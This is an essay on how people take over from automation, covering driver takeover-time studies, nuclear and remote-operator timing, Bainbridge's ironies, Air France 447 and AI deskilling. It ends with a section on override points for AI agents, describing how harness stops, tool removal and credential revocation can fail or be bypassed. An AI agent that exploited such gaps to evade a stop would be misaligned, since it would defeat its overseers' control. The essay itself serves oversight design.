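*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, measured from the request or the hazard to the driver's first intervention. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and five used real cars. Drivers were doing another task, such as reading or texting, in 377 of the 520 experimental conditions.

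The 520 results are averages for groups of drivers, although Liang and colleagues describe them as 520 takeovers. They range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, which shows how much the experiments differed but not how slow the slowest individual drivers were.

Several features of the studies affect the average:

| Difference between conditions | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
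| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s |
| Any takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover in the experiment | −1.00 s |

The first row shows that people take longer when they have more time. The average of nearly 20 seconds came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Those drivers may have been able to respond faster, but they had time to check the mirrors and adjust their seats. A short takeover time isn't necessarily a good sign, since in some experiments drivers given little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

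The last row gives a reason for caution in applying the average to ordinary motorists. Most of the studies tested each participant under several conditions, so many of the takeovers weren't the driver's first. A motorist who receives a request once every few months is closer to a first-time participant. The average also leaves out drivers who never responded, whom a safety margin most needs to cover. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results can't be used to set a safe time budget.

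#### Drivers who set their own pace

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure. Twenty-six drivers in a simulator either monitored the automation or read a newspaper, and took back control when the car asked. Drivers who were reading took longer, and their times varied more. Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph.

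*Transition to Manual* (Eriksson, Banks and Stanton, 2017) then compared simulator results, apparently from the same 26 people, with those of 12 drivers in a Tesla on English motorways. The Tesla drivers were responsible for supervising the car, and a safety driver sat beside them.

| | Simulator | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Median takeover time | 4.56 s | 3.08 s |
| Fastest | 1.97 s | 1.21 s |
| Slowest | 25.75 s | 15.41 s |

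The motorway drivers may have responded faster because the danger was real. But they had also received extra driver training, and they could switch off the automation with a stalk or a pedal, while the simulator drivers had to find a button on a touchscreen. Designers therefore can't use the comparison to correct every simulator result.

The slowest times are also hard to interpret. The researchers told both groups to take over only when they felt it was safe, so a driver who waited 15 seconds may have been slow or may have been letting a lorry pass. On the other hand, requests to take control or give it back came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers always knew another was coming. That should have kept them more alert than a motorist watching a film.

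Professional supervisors respond even faster. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2015 Google report in which the company's test drivers responded to 272 failures of its prototypes on public roads in an average of 0.84 seconds. Their job was to watch the automation, so their average is a poor guide for designing a car that lets its owner read.

The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports the researchers' advice to design for the range of takeover times, not just the average. Eriksson and colleagues suggest covering people from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as designers of seats and doorways do. But allowing too little time for the slowest 5% of drivers may cause a crash, which is far more serious than the bumped heads caused by a low doorway. Takeovers therefore need a stricter limit, especially where the car cannot respond safely on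 its own.

### From takeover times to a time budget

Takeover times have a long upper tail because a driver can respond much more slowly than average but not much faster. Researchers often describe this shape with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

As an illustration, suppose that the median takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 0.6. The numbers are assumptions, not measurements from any one study. The 99th percentile is then

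2.5 × e^(0.6 × 2.33) ≈ 10 s,

so about one driver in 100 would miss a 10-second budget. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 m in that time. The mean of the same distribution is 3.0 seconds, and a budget of that length would fail 38% of drivers.

If each takeover were an independent draw from this distribution, with a one in 100 chance of missing the budget, a driver who received two requests a week would miss it about once a year.

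The calculation so far covers only the time to the driver's first input. If the driver then needs four seconds to steady the car and steer round the hazard, the first input has to come within six seconds. With the same distribution, about one driver in 14 would be too late. Getting the failure rate back to one in 100 would require a 14-second budget, or about 500 m of road.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the logarithmic standard deviation is 0.8 instead of 0.6, the failure rate for the plain 10-second budget rises from one in 100 to one in 24, even though the median response time is the same. An experiment with 20 or 30 participants can estimate the median fairly well, but it includes very few of the slow responses that determine whether the budget is long enough. A smooth curve fitted to awake drivers also won't account for a driver who is asleep, or for a pilot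 who needs many minutes to become fully alert after waking.

#### What researchers recommend

Many experiments have given distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. In the illustration above, about one driver in 23 would need longer than that, even with no time allowed for stabilising. Liang and colleagues cite studies that also found seven seconds too short for many drivers. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

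Liang and colleagues split the budget into the predicted takeover time and a buffer. Across the studies they could use, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, so the driver needs more than twice as long after the first input as before it. These averages are only a rough guide, because the studies used different hazards and different definitions of success. In one experiment that compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit.

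A longer time budget isn't always better, according to the review. A driver who gets a request too early may see nothing wrong and dismiss it as a false alarm. But the review doesn't quantify this effect, and preferences vary. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. An early request that annoys the driver also seems less serious than a late one that leaves no room to stop, as long as the driver doesn't learn to ignore such requests.

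Liang and colleagues propose that the car adjust the time allowed to suit the driver. If a camera detected that the driver was holding a tablet, the car would request a takeover earlier. But it can't do so before its sensors detect the hazard. If they first detect a blocked lane at 360 m, a driver at 130 km/h has ten seconds, whatever the camera shows. At 80 km/h the driver would have about 16 seconds, so an adaptive system would do better to slow the car as soon as it detects that the driver is poorly prepared. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that look farther ahead, communication between vehicles, and a ban on handheld tasks where takeovers can be urgent.

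Talking to the driver can also use up the time allowed for a takeover. Feng considers cars that ask questions, interpret the answers and choose what to ask next. Asking which lane is open might reveal whether the driver has understood the roadworks, but it takes time and attention that the driver may need for steering. Feng proposes planning the conversation and the driving together, so that the plan covers how long the car can wait for a reply and what it will do if none comes.

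Some cars already on the road give drivers almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars on roads that exceeded the limits of their steering automation. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A warning this late can help only a driver who is already watching the road with hands near the wheel.

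### When nobody responds

Some drivers will always miss the deadline, so the car needs a fallback that works without them. UN Regulation 157 requires one for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed on motorway-type roads without needing the driver to watch.

When the driver needs to take back control, the system issues a "transition demand", a warning that becomes more insistent if the driver doesn't react. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its own lane. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand starts before beginning the manoeuvre, but it may begin at once if it has a severe failure.

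If the system can foresee the end of the stretch it can handle, such as a motorway exit, it must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before that point. A car travelling at 130 km/h and braking at 4 m/s² covers about 360 m during the ten-second wait and another 160 m during the nine seconds of braking, so the system must make the request at least 520 m in advance.

In the earlier illustration, the slowest driver in 100 ran out of road. Under the regulation, that driver's car should begin to stop, and the driver can still take over while it slows. The ten seconds are therefore better understood as the shortest time the car must wait before it begins to stop than as proof that a person can take over in that time. Stopping reduces the risk of a slow takeover but doesn't remove it, because a car standing in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. If an obstacle appears suddenly within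 the ten seconds, the system has to brake or steer by itself.

The regulation also lets the driver override the system without waiting for a request. Turning the steering wheel overrides the automatic steering, but only if the driver applies enough force for long enough to rule out an accidental knock. Braking harder than the system overrides its control of speed, and pressing the accelerator may too.

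The steering threshold requires the same compromise as the cancel button on an emergency autoland system. A low threshold lets a sleeping driver take control by accidentally bumping the wheel with a knee, while a high one delays a driver who has seen something the sensors missed. The regulation partly addresses this by making the threshold depend on whether the driver is attentive.

### Minimum times in nuclear plants

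Designers of nuclear power plants start with the time that operators need, whereas car designers often start with the time that the hazard allows and ask how many drivers can meet it. Under the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, a designer may count on an operator's action in the safety analysis, or "credit" it, only if the plant would stay safe for at least a set minimum time while the operators diagnose the event and act.

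Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pump has to start within 8 minutes of a leak, and that the designer must allow at least 20 minutes for an operator to act in this kind of event. The designer can't rely on an operator to start the pump, however quickly a good crew does it in training. The pump has to start automatically, or the plant needs enough water in reserve to stay safe for 20 minutes without the pump.

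The method prevents designers from shortening the assumed response time until the design passes. After the 737 MAX accidents, the FAA similarly stopped relying on a fast response from the crew. But a minimum time doesn't guarantee success, because operators who have misdiagnosed an event can spend 20 minutes doing the wrong thing.

A car on a motorway can't stay safe for 20 minutes while its driver works out what is wrong. Under the nuclear rule, the automation would therefore handle the urgent part of the response, and the driver would take over afterwards. Regulation 157 partly follows this approach by requiring the car to brake for sudden obstacles and to stop if nobody responds.

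### Remote operators with many vehicles

A driverless taxi has nobody on board who can take over. When it meets a situation it can't resolve, it can stop and request help from a remote operator, who may be serving many other vehicles. The right side of the time condition then also includes the time the vehicle waits for an operator to become free.

Take a fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each of which asks for help once every two hours. An operator needs one minute per request. The fleet produces 500 requests an hour, so the average number of busy operators is

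500 × 1 / 60 ≈ 8.

If each vehicle sends a request every ten minutes instead, the fleet produces 6,000 requests an hour and keeps 100 operators busy. The company needs 12 times as many people, even though the cars, the operators and the length of each request are the same.

A company with 16 operators on duty would have twice the average number it needed on an ordinary day. With requests arriving at random, vehicles would seldom have to wait. Now suppose that some event makes each car ask for help ten minutes after its last answer and stay where it is until an operator replies. The 16 operators can answer 16 requests a minute, which keeps only 160 cars moving. At any moment they are helping another 16, while the remaining 824 stand still, each waiting about 51 minutes for its turn.

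The ordinary calculation fails because it treats the requests as independent. A power cut, a flood or a faulty map can make hundreds of cars request help at once, so the remote operators face a common-cause failure. Training them to answer in 50 seconds instead of 60 would make little difference. The company would need far more staff on call, or cars that could handle the event with fewer requests.

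Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions when a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights. According to the company, its cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm this. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer.

Each car could wait safely by stopping, so a single unanswered request was not an emergency. But a stopped car takes up road space, and an ambulance behind it may have much less time to spare than the taxi's passenger. One remedy is to let an operator tell every car in the affected area at once how to treat dark traffic lights. That would replace hundreds of requests with a single decision, but a wrong decision would affect every car.

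## Keeping people able to take over

Extra time helps people only if they can still do the task and work out what the system has been doing. Automation tends to weaken both abilities, as Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants and flight decks.

### Bainbridge's argument

Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

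Automation deprives operators of practice at controlling a plant manually. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new output level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. This sense of timing deteriorates without use, so a skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a novice. If the plant then responds oddly, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or a clumsy correction.

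Operators' knowledge also fades when they don't use it often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching doesn't replace this. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 depended on operators who had learned their skills through manual control, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

The operator's remaining job is monitoring, which people do badly. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect these events instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer makes a decision because it is faster and more accurate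 than the operator, the operator can't check its working in real time and can at best judge whether the result looks acceptable.

The operator then has to take over when the task is hardest, because something has gone wrong and handling it takes unusual actions and more skill than average. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has just heard an alarm has to act without that preparation.

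Some operators seem to have understood the problem themselves. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

More reliable automation gives operators even less practice. Suppose a pilot flies 800 hours a year. If the automation fails once in 1,000 hours, the pilot deals with a failure about every 15 months. If it fails once in 100,000 hours, the average gap is 125 years. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

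More reliable automation can make a system safer overall even when it leaves the pilot less practised at handling failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a practised pilot mishandles 5% of failures and an unpractised one mishandles 50%. If the less reliable automation fails once in 1,000 hours and the more reliable automation once in 100,000, the first system has a mishandled failure once in 20,000 hours and the second once in 200,000, so the second is ten times safer. But a safety analysis that still assumed the pilot mishandled 5% of failures would predict one mishandled failure in 2 million hours for the second system, which is ten times too optimistic.

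### What people miss while the automation works

In this field, complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability justifies. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effect on performance. Participants had to detect failures of an automated system while doing other tasks. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, those using the system with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures.

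When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This complicates Bainbridge's argument by suggesting that people miss failures partly because they give their attention to tasks that seem to need it more. That is often a reasonable choice, which makes it hard to train away. The experiment can't show what happens over years, because researchers have to produce several failures in a short time to measure detection, and an airline pilot may wait a whole career for one.

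Automation bias is a related problem. People accept a machine's output without question, or fail to act because it hasn't alerted them. Sellen and Horvitz, in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), describe both forms among pilots and expect the same from people who work with AI. One of their examples of a late takeover is China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that automatic control can hide a developing failure by correcting for its effects, and had argued that automatic systems should therefore fail obviously.

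A person who has missed the build-up to a failure is out of the loop, meaning they no longer follow the automation well enough to replace it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task in which a program gave expert advice and then failed. Participants kept a better understanding of the situation when they had more control over the task, and those with a poorer understanding took longer to make decisions after the failure. The researchers thought the most likely cause of the poorer understanding was the change from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer.

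How well people can take over also depends on which part of the work they keep. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), 30 participants controlled a simulated task with different divisions of labour between person and computer. While everything worked, performance improved most when the computer carried out the chosen actions. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

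Even a small remaining role can help. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes a simulated attack mission in which the computer found and identified the target, then either released the weapon or left that decision to the pilot. Pilots who kept the final decision responded faster on a separate monitoring task. These pilots had one meaningful decision to make, so the result doesn't show that a long series of routine approvals would have the same effect.

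Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As automation increased, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse after the automation failed. These harms were most likely when automation went from helping a person interpret information to choosing what to do.

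### The nuclear studies that found no trade-off

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the same trade-off among professional operators in realistic simulations of nuclear control rooms and did not find it. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, they question whether results from simple laboratory tasks apply to real workplaces.

The difference may lie in the people. Laboratory participants may have learned the task that morning, so they know it only from working by hand. Control-room operators have years of training, written procedures and colleagues, and can understand the plant without having done all the work by hand that day.

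The time available could also explain it. Many events in a nuclear plant leave operators minutes to look at the displays and discuss them, and plant designers don't rely on people for the fastest responses. An operator who starts out of the loop can use those minutes to catch up. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem-solvers when they aren't rushed. If this explanation is right, the trade-off should reappear when an expert crew has only seconds to respond.

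A third possibility is that the trade-off existed but the studies couldn't detect it. Realistic simulators are expensive, professional crews are scarce, and scenarios differ in difficulty, all of which can hide a moderate effect. The results are still a good reason not to apply the laboratory findings to every control room, but a weaker reason to assume that experts are immune to the trade-off.

### Which flying skills fade

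In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. They varied how much automation the pilots could use, graded their flying and asked them what they were thinking about.

The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking their position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds tended to wander while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

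Bainbridge expected both physical and mental skills to fade, so the result supports only half of her prediction. The researchers tested the pilots once and had no record of how well they had flown years before, so they couldn't measure fading directly. Still, the result suggests that an airline could give its pilots plenty of practice at moving the controls and neglect the mental skills they are more likely to lack.

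### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain left two co-pilots at the controls and went to rest. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and one of the displayed speeds fell from about 275 knots to 60.

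BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) gives the sequence.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying takes control and soon pulls the nose up |
| 11 s | The pilot monitoring says they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The speed on the left display becomes valid again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts and sounds continuously for 54 seconds |
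| 92 s | The pilot monitoring takes priority, and the pilot flying takes it back almost at once |
| 97 s | The captain returns |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The aircraft could still be flown without airspeed readings if the crew kept the wings level and held a suitable pitch and thrust until the readings returned. But the flight computers had switched to a control law that had no stall protection and changed how the aircraft responded in roll. The pilot flying moved the stick from side to side almost to its limits while pulling back. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled at about 38,000 feet.

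#### Startle, surprise and a confusing cockpit

Startle is a brief, automatic reaction to something sudden, such as a loud alarm. Surprise occurs when events don't match what a person expects, and it can last until the person has made sense of them. BEA uses "startle effect" to cover much of both. It considers the first abrupt pull on the stick fairly easy to explain, since the autopilot had disconnected at night, in turbulence, and the display may have shown a loss of about 300 feet.

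The pilot's persistence is harder to explain. Before the failure, he had wanted to climb above the cloud, and he later seemed to fear that the aircraft was flying too fast. He may also have followed the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show where to point the nose. The bars disappeared and came back several times, and at one point they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA could not establish which of these explanations was right.

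The cockpit displays and alerts did little to help the crew diagnose the problem. The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed but displayed no message saying so. Instead, the pilots saw a rapidly changing list of consequences, including a maximum speed but no minimum. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning and competed with everything else they needed to hear.

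The stall warning then became misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the warning even though the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by wrongly pulling back, and the warning stopped.

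BEA compared 17 similar events on other flights and found that crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and that many regarded the stall warning as inconsistent with the situation. Those flights had stayed close to their intended paths, so Air France, Airbus and the authorities considered the existing procedure an adequate safeguard and concentrated on replacing the probes. The first new probes reached Air France six days before the accident.

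#### Why two more pilots did not save the flight

The pilot monitoring noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. BEA thinks these instructions were imprecise but would have been enough in the short term. The nose came down a little, and the pilot monitoring apparently took this to mean that his colleague was correcting the problem. He went back to looking for the fault. He couldn't easily see the other sidestick. He also switched the source of his colleague's speed display just as the original source was about to recover, which prolonged the false reading.

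By the time the long stall warning began, the pilot not flying was trying to call the captain. When he finally took control, he moved the stick to the left but didn't lower the nose, so keeping priority alone would not have ended the stall. Near the end, both pilots again moved their sticks at the same time, and the pilot flying gave up the controls about 40 seconds before impact.

It was also unclear who was leading. The captain had implied, but not formally said, that the less experienced co-pilot would replace him. The other co-pilot had more than twice the flying hours and naturally began to take charge. Neither had trained specifically to work as a crew of two co-pilots.

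The captain had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he had been out of the cockpit for the critical minute and a half. When he came in, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, the displayed speeds were invalid and the stall warning had just stopped. His colleagues told him that they had lost control and had tried everything. To diagnose the stall, he needed to know that the pilot flying had been holding the nose up, but nobody told him. He was like the operator Bainbridge describes, who arrives without time to build up a picture of the plant. BEA considers that within about 20 seconds of his return, only an exceptionally purposeful crew that understood the situation might have recovered.

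The three pilots were therefore not independent backups. They relied on the same displays and warnings, and their training had the same gap. Each had practised handling unreliable airspeed once in an A330 simulator, and the pilot flying had done so only four months before. The exercise simulated a failure just after take-off, with no alarms and the normal control law still active. The pilots therefore learned to recognise a version of the failure that looked quite different from the one they met.

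The co-pilots had no training in manual flying at high altitude, and routine flights had given the pilot flying little manual practice. In the previous six months, he had logged 368 hours, 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes around each take-off and landing, he had less than three hours of manual flying, or under 1% of the total.

### What the remedies achieve

#### Practice by hand

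Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator where this is impractical. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

Practising hand flying near the ground may do little to prepare a pilot to fly by hand in thin air at 35,000 feet. The results from the 747 simulator suggest that pilots should also practise navigation and fault-finding without the usual displays. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot but still follows the flight director practises only part of the task, because a crew may also need to ignore the flight director's guidance, as the Air France crew needed to.

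#### Training for surprise

Airline crews usually know roughly which failures a training session will contain. BEA points out that this removes the surprise, so crews don't get to learn how surprise affects their judgement and teamwork.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that pilots in a simulator followed the steps for recovering from a stall less well when it was unexpected than when they knew it was coming. A pass in an announced exercise therefore overstates how well a pilot will perform in service.

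In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), the same researchers compared predictable practice with varied, unpredictable practice. Pilots given the unpredictable practice coped better with a later surprise test. This is more useful evidence than a pilot's opinion of the course, because the test used a situation the pilots had not rehearsed. But the groups were small, and success in a simulator shortly after training doesn't show how much of the benefit remains after a year of uneventful flights.

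Unpredictable training also fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies, since nobody can rehearse an unknown fault. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence that the instructions lack. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the point to training and procedures in general, which treat variation in human behaviour as a weakness even though they depend on people adapting. Air France 447 is still a reason to keep some simple drills. Two pilots improvised under pressure, and a memorised pitch and thrust setting for high altitude would have served them better.

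#### Displays that keep people informed

A display can shorten the time a person needs to understand the situation and take over. After the accident, BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots can read directly. Such an indicator might have shown the captain that the aircraft was stalled without anyone having to tell him what had happened. BEA based this recommendation on its reconstruction of the accident rather than on a comparison of crews with and without the indicator.

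More information can also make matters worse. The flight director gave the Air France crew clear guidance, and it may have seemed trustworthy because it reappeared. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer assistance reduced performance because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. She also suspected that operators might learn less about the process from a display so clear that they don't have to think about it.

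#### Automation that hands work back

Automation can return a task to the operator from time to time, even when nothing is wrong. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants monitored an automated engine display while doing two other tasks, and they detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. After the automation took over again, those participants detected significantly more failures than participants who had not done the task by hand.

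A later dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, found a less encouraging result. Thirty participants alternated between manual control and five kinds of automation, and the share of time under automation ranged from none to all. This share had little effect on their awareness or performance compared with the kind of automation, but it did affect their workload and how well they did a second task.

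These findings may be compatible, because noticing a failure is different from understanding a situation or controlling it well. A short period of manual control may remind people to check the automation without restoring a skill they have lost. It also adds two transfers of control, each of which could cause confusion, so designers should schedule it for a quiet time.

Handing a task back to operators while the automation is working would be better than deliberately making the automation less reliable, because it avoids undermining their trust. Varying reliability kept people alert in the 1993 experiment, but Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a system that failed too often.

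### Professionals who use AI

Some of the first field evidence that AI assistance may weaken professional skills comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during an examination. They compared colonoscopies performed without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer, in a smaller share of patients in these unassisted examinations after the AI was introduced.

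The study observed ordinary practice and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier patients, perhaps because doctors used AI when they expected to find something. Workloads may also have changed over the same period. A randomised trial that tested the same doctors without AI before and after months of using it would be much stronger evidence.

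The lower detection rate also doesn't show why the doctors found fewer adenomas. They may have become worse at recognising them, or they may have got used to waiting for the AI to point something out. Either would harm patients, but the remedies differ. Doctors who had become worse at recognising adenomas would need practice, while a habit of waiting might disappear after a few sessions without the AI. The study didn't follow the doctors through retraining, so it can't show how quickly they would recover.

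Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that supervising an agent gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Their evidence includes research on experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct once it passed its tests. They also cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays.

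This evidence shows more about how people work with AI than about whether they have lost the ability to work without it. A programmer who skips a check may still be able to perform it, and lower brain activity during assisted writing may reflect less effort. Evidence from aviation and medicine makes it plausible that people who supervise agents will lose skills over the long term, but showing this would require repeatedly testing the same people's unaided work over several years.

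The outlook is worse for beginners, because a new programmer who starts with an agent may never acquire the skills that an experienced one risks losing by no longer writing code. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people need solid knowledge of a task before they can take it over. Bainbridge had the same concern about later generations of plant operators. Refresher training can't solve this problem for people who never learned the skills.

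Sellen and Horvitz note that airlines have simulators in which instructors regularly introduce faults. A company that expects its staff to take over from AI could do something similar by having them do some real tasks unaided and diagnose faults planted in other tasks. Sellen and Horvitz also suggest reversing the roles where possible, so that the person does the work and the AI checks it, as a spellchecker does. This saves less time, but the person practises every day and already knows the state of the work when the AI fails.

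## Building an override for AI agents

Practice helps a person take over from an AI agent only if the agent's design includes a point where they can step in. An agent is built around a model that reads and produces text. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests for actions such as running a command, changing a file or sending an email. The model can't carry out these requests itself. A separate program, which developers often call the harness, receives each tool call, checks whether the rules allow it, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

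Many tools act on other systems, such as a company's database or a bank. Those systems accept commands because the harness presents valid credentials, which may be passwords, keys or temporary tokens. Once another system has accepted a command, the effects no longer depend on the agent.

| Where a person steps in | What the person can do | What may continue anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Give it a new instruction | Everything, if the model misreads the instruction |
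| Harness | Pause the loop, or require approval for each tool call | Tool calls that have already started |
| Tools | Remove a tool or limit its use | The same action through another tool |
| Credentials | Revoke them | Commands that the other system has already accepted |
| Other systems | Undo the change or restore a backup | Consequences elsewhere, such as a payment |

Telling the model to stop is the weakest of these interventions, because the instruction is only more text for it to process. A stop built into the harness works whatever the model produces next, as long as the agent cannot bypass the harness.

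Removing one tool from an agent may achieve less than it seems to. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article by the AI company Anthropic about its coding agent, reports that in June 2026 about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered any Python program, and a Python program can delete a file as easily as a delete tool can.

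Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers intervene by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, watching it live and reviewing the result. Not every agent allows such intervention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) classifies agents on a five-level scale of user roles, and at the top level the user can only observe.

### How the earlier designs translate

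| Earlier design | Counterpart for an agent | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus priority button | A stop that blocks further tool calls | Close | Both shut out one controller whatever it does next, but a tool call already under way continues |
| 737 cutout switches | Revoked credentials | Close | Both remove the power to act, and both can disable the person's controls too |
| Control law | A reduced set of permissions | Loose | A degraded control law removes protections and gives the pilot more to do, while reduced permissions restrict the agent |
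| "I have control" | A recorded change of owner | Loose | A pilot can hear the call and let go, but a record has no effect unless software checks it |
| Minimum risk manoeuvre | A defined safe stopping point | Loose | A car can nearly always brake to a halt, but a safe place to stop a task depends on the task |

A stop in the harness only shuts out the agent, so the person still needs a way to do the work, whereas the priority button leaves a pilot flying the aircraft. The stop should also last until somebody deliberately lifts it, unlike the priority a pilot gets from a short press of the button.

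If an agent works through an engineer's own account, revoking its access also locks out the engineer, just as shutting off the 737's faulty automation also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The agent therefore needs separate credentials. Some systems also issue tokens that stay valid until they expire, so the agent may keep its access for minutes or hours after someone revokes it.

In Claude Code's "auto mode", an automatic classifier, separate from the agent, checks each tool call and blocks those that look dangerous. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user to approve actions. This fallback resembles a change of control law, such as an Airbus dropping to direct law, more closely than a simple cut in permissions does, because the automation does less and the person does more. The person may have approved nothing for hours and now has to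 judge the actions that caused trouble, which is the situation Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

A recorded change of owner could be stronger than a spoken call. The Air Tahiti co-pilot kept acting after the captain's call. If the database accepts changes only from the current owner, the agent can't keep making them after the transfer.

### Stopping a database move halfway

In this invented example, an agent is moving an online shop's records to a new database while the shop stays open and takes 100 orders a minute. The agent first copies the existing records. It then switches the shop's 20 servers to the new database one at a time, at five seconds each, and transfers any orders that reached the old database in the meantime. Finally, it deletes the old database.

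After 12 of the 20 servers have switched to the new database, an engineer sees an error message and presses stop. The agent could switch the other eight in 40 seconds. If it stops at once instead, 12 servers go on sending orders to the new database and eight to the old one. During the half hour the engineer spends looking for the cause, the new database collects 1,800 orders and the old one 1,200. Neither has a correct stock count, so the shop can sell the same last item twice, and somebody will have to merge the orders by hand.

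If the error was only a slow connection, the engineer should have let the agent finish the step. But if the agent has copied the customers' addresses without their flat numbers, rolling back is better, because finishing would send every order to a database with faulty addresses. Switching the 12 servers back takes a minute, so even if the engineer starts immediately, the new database will have received about 60 orders by the end, and somebody will have to copy them into the old one.

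| Stage of the move | Stop at once | Finish the step | Roll back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying records | Safe, because the shop still uses the old database | Safe, but takes longer | Delete the partial copy |
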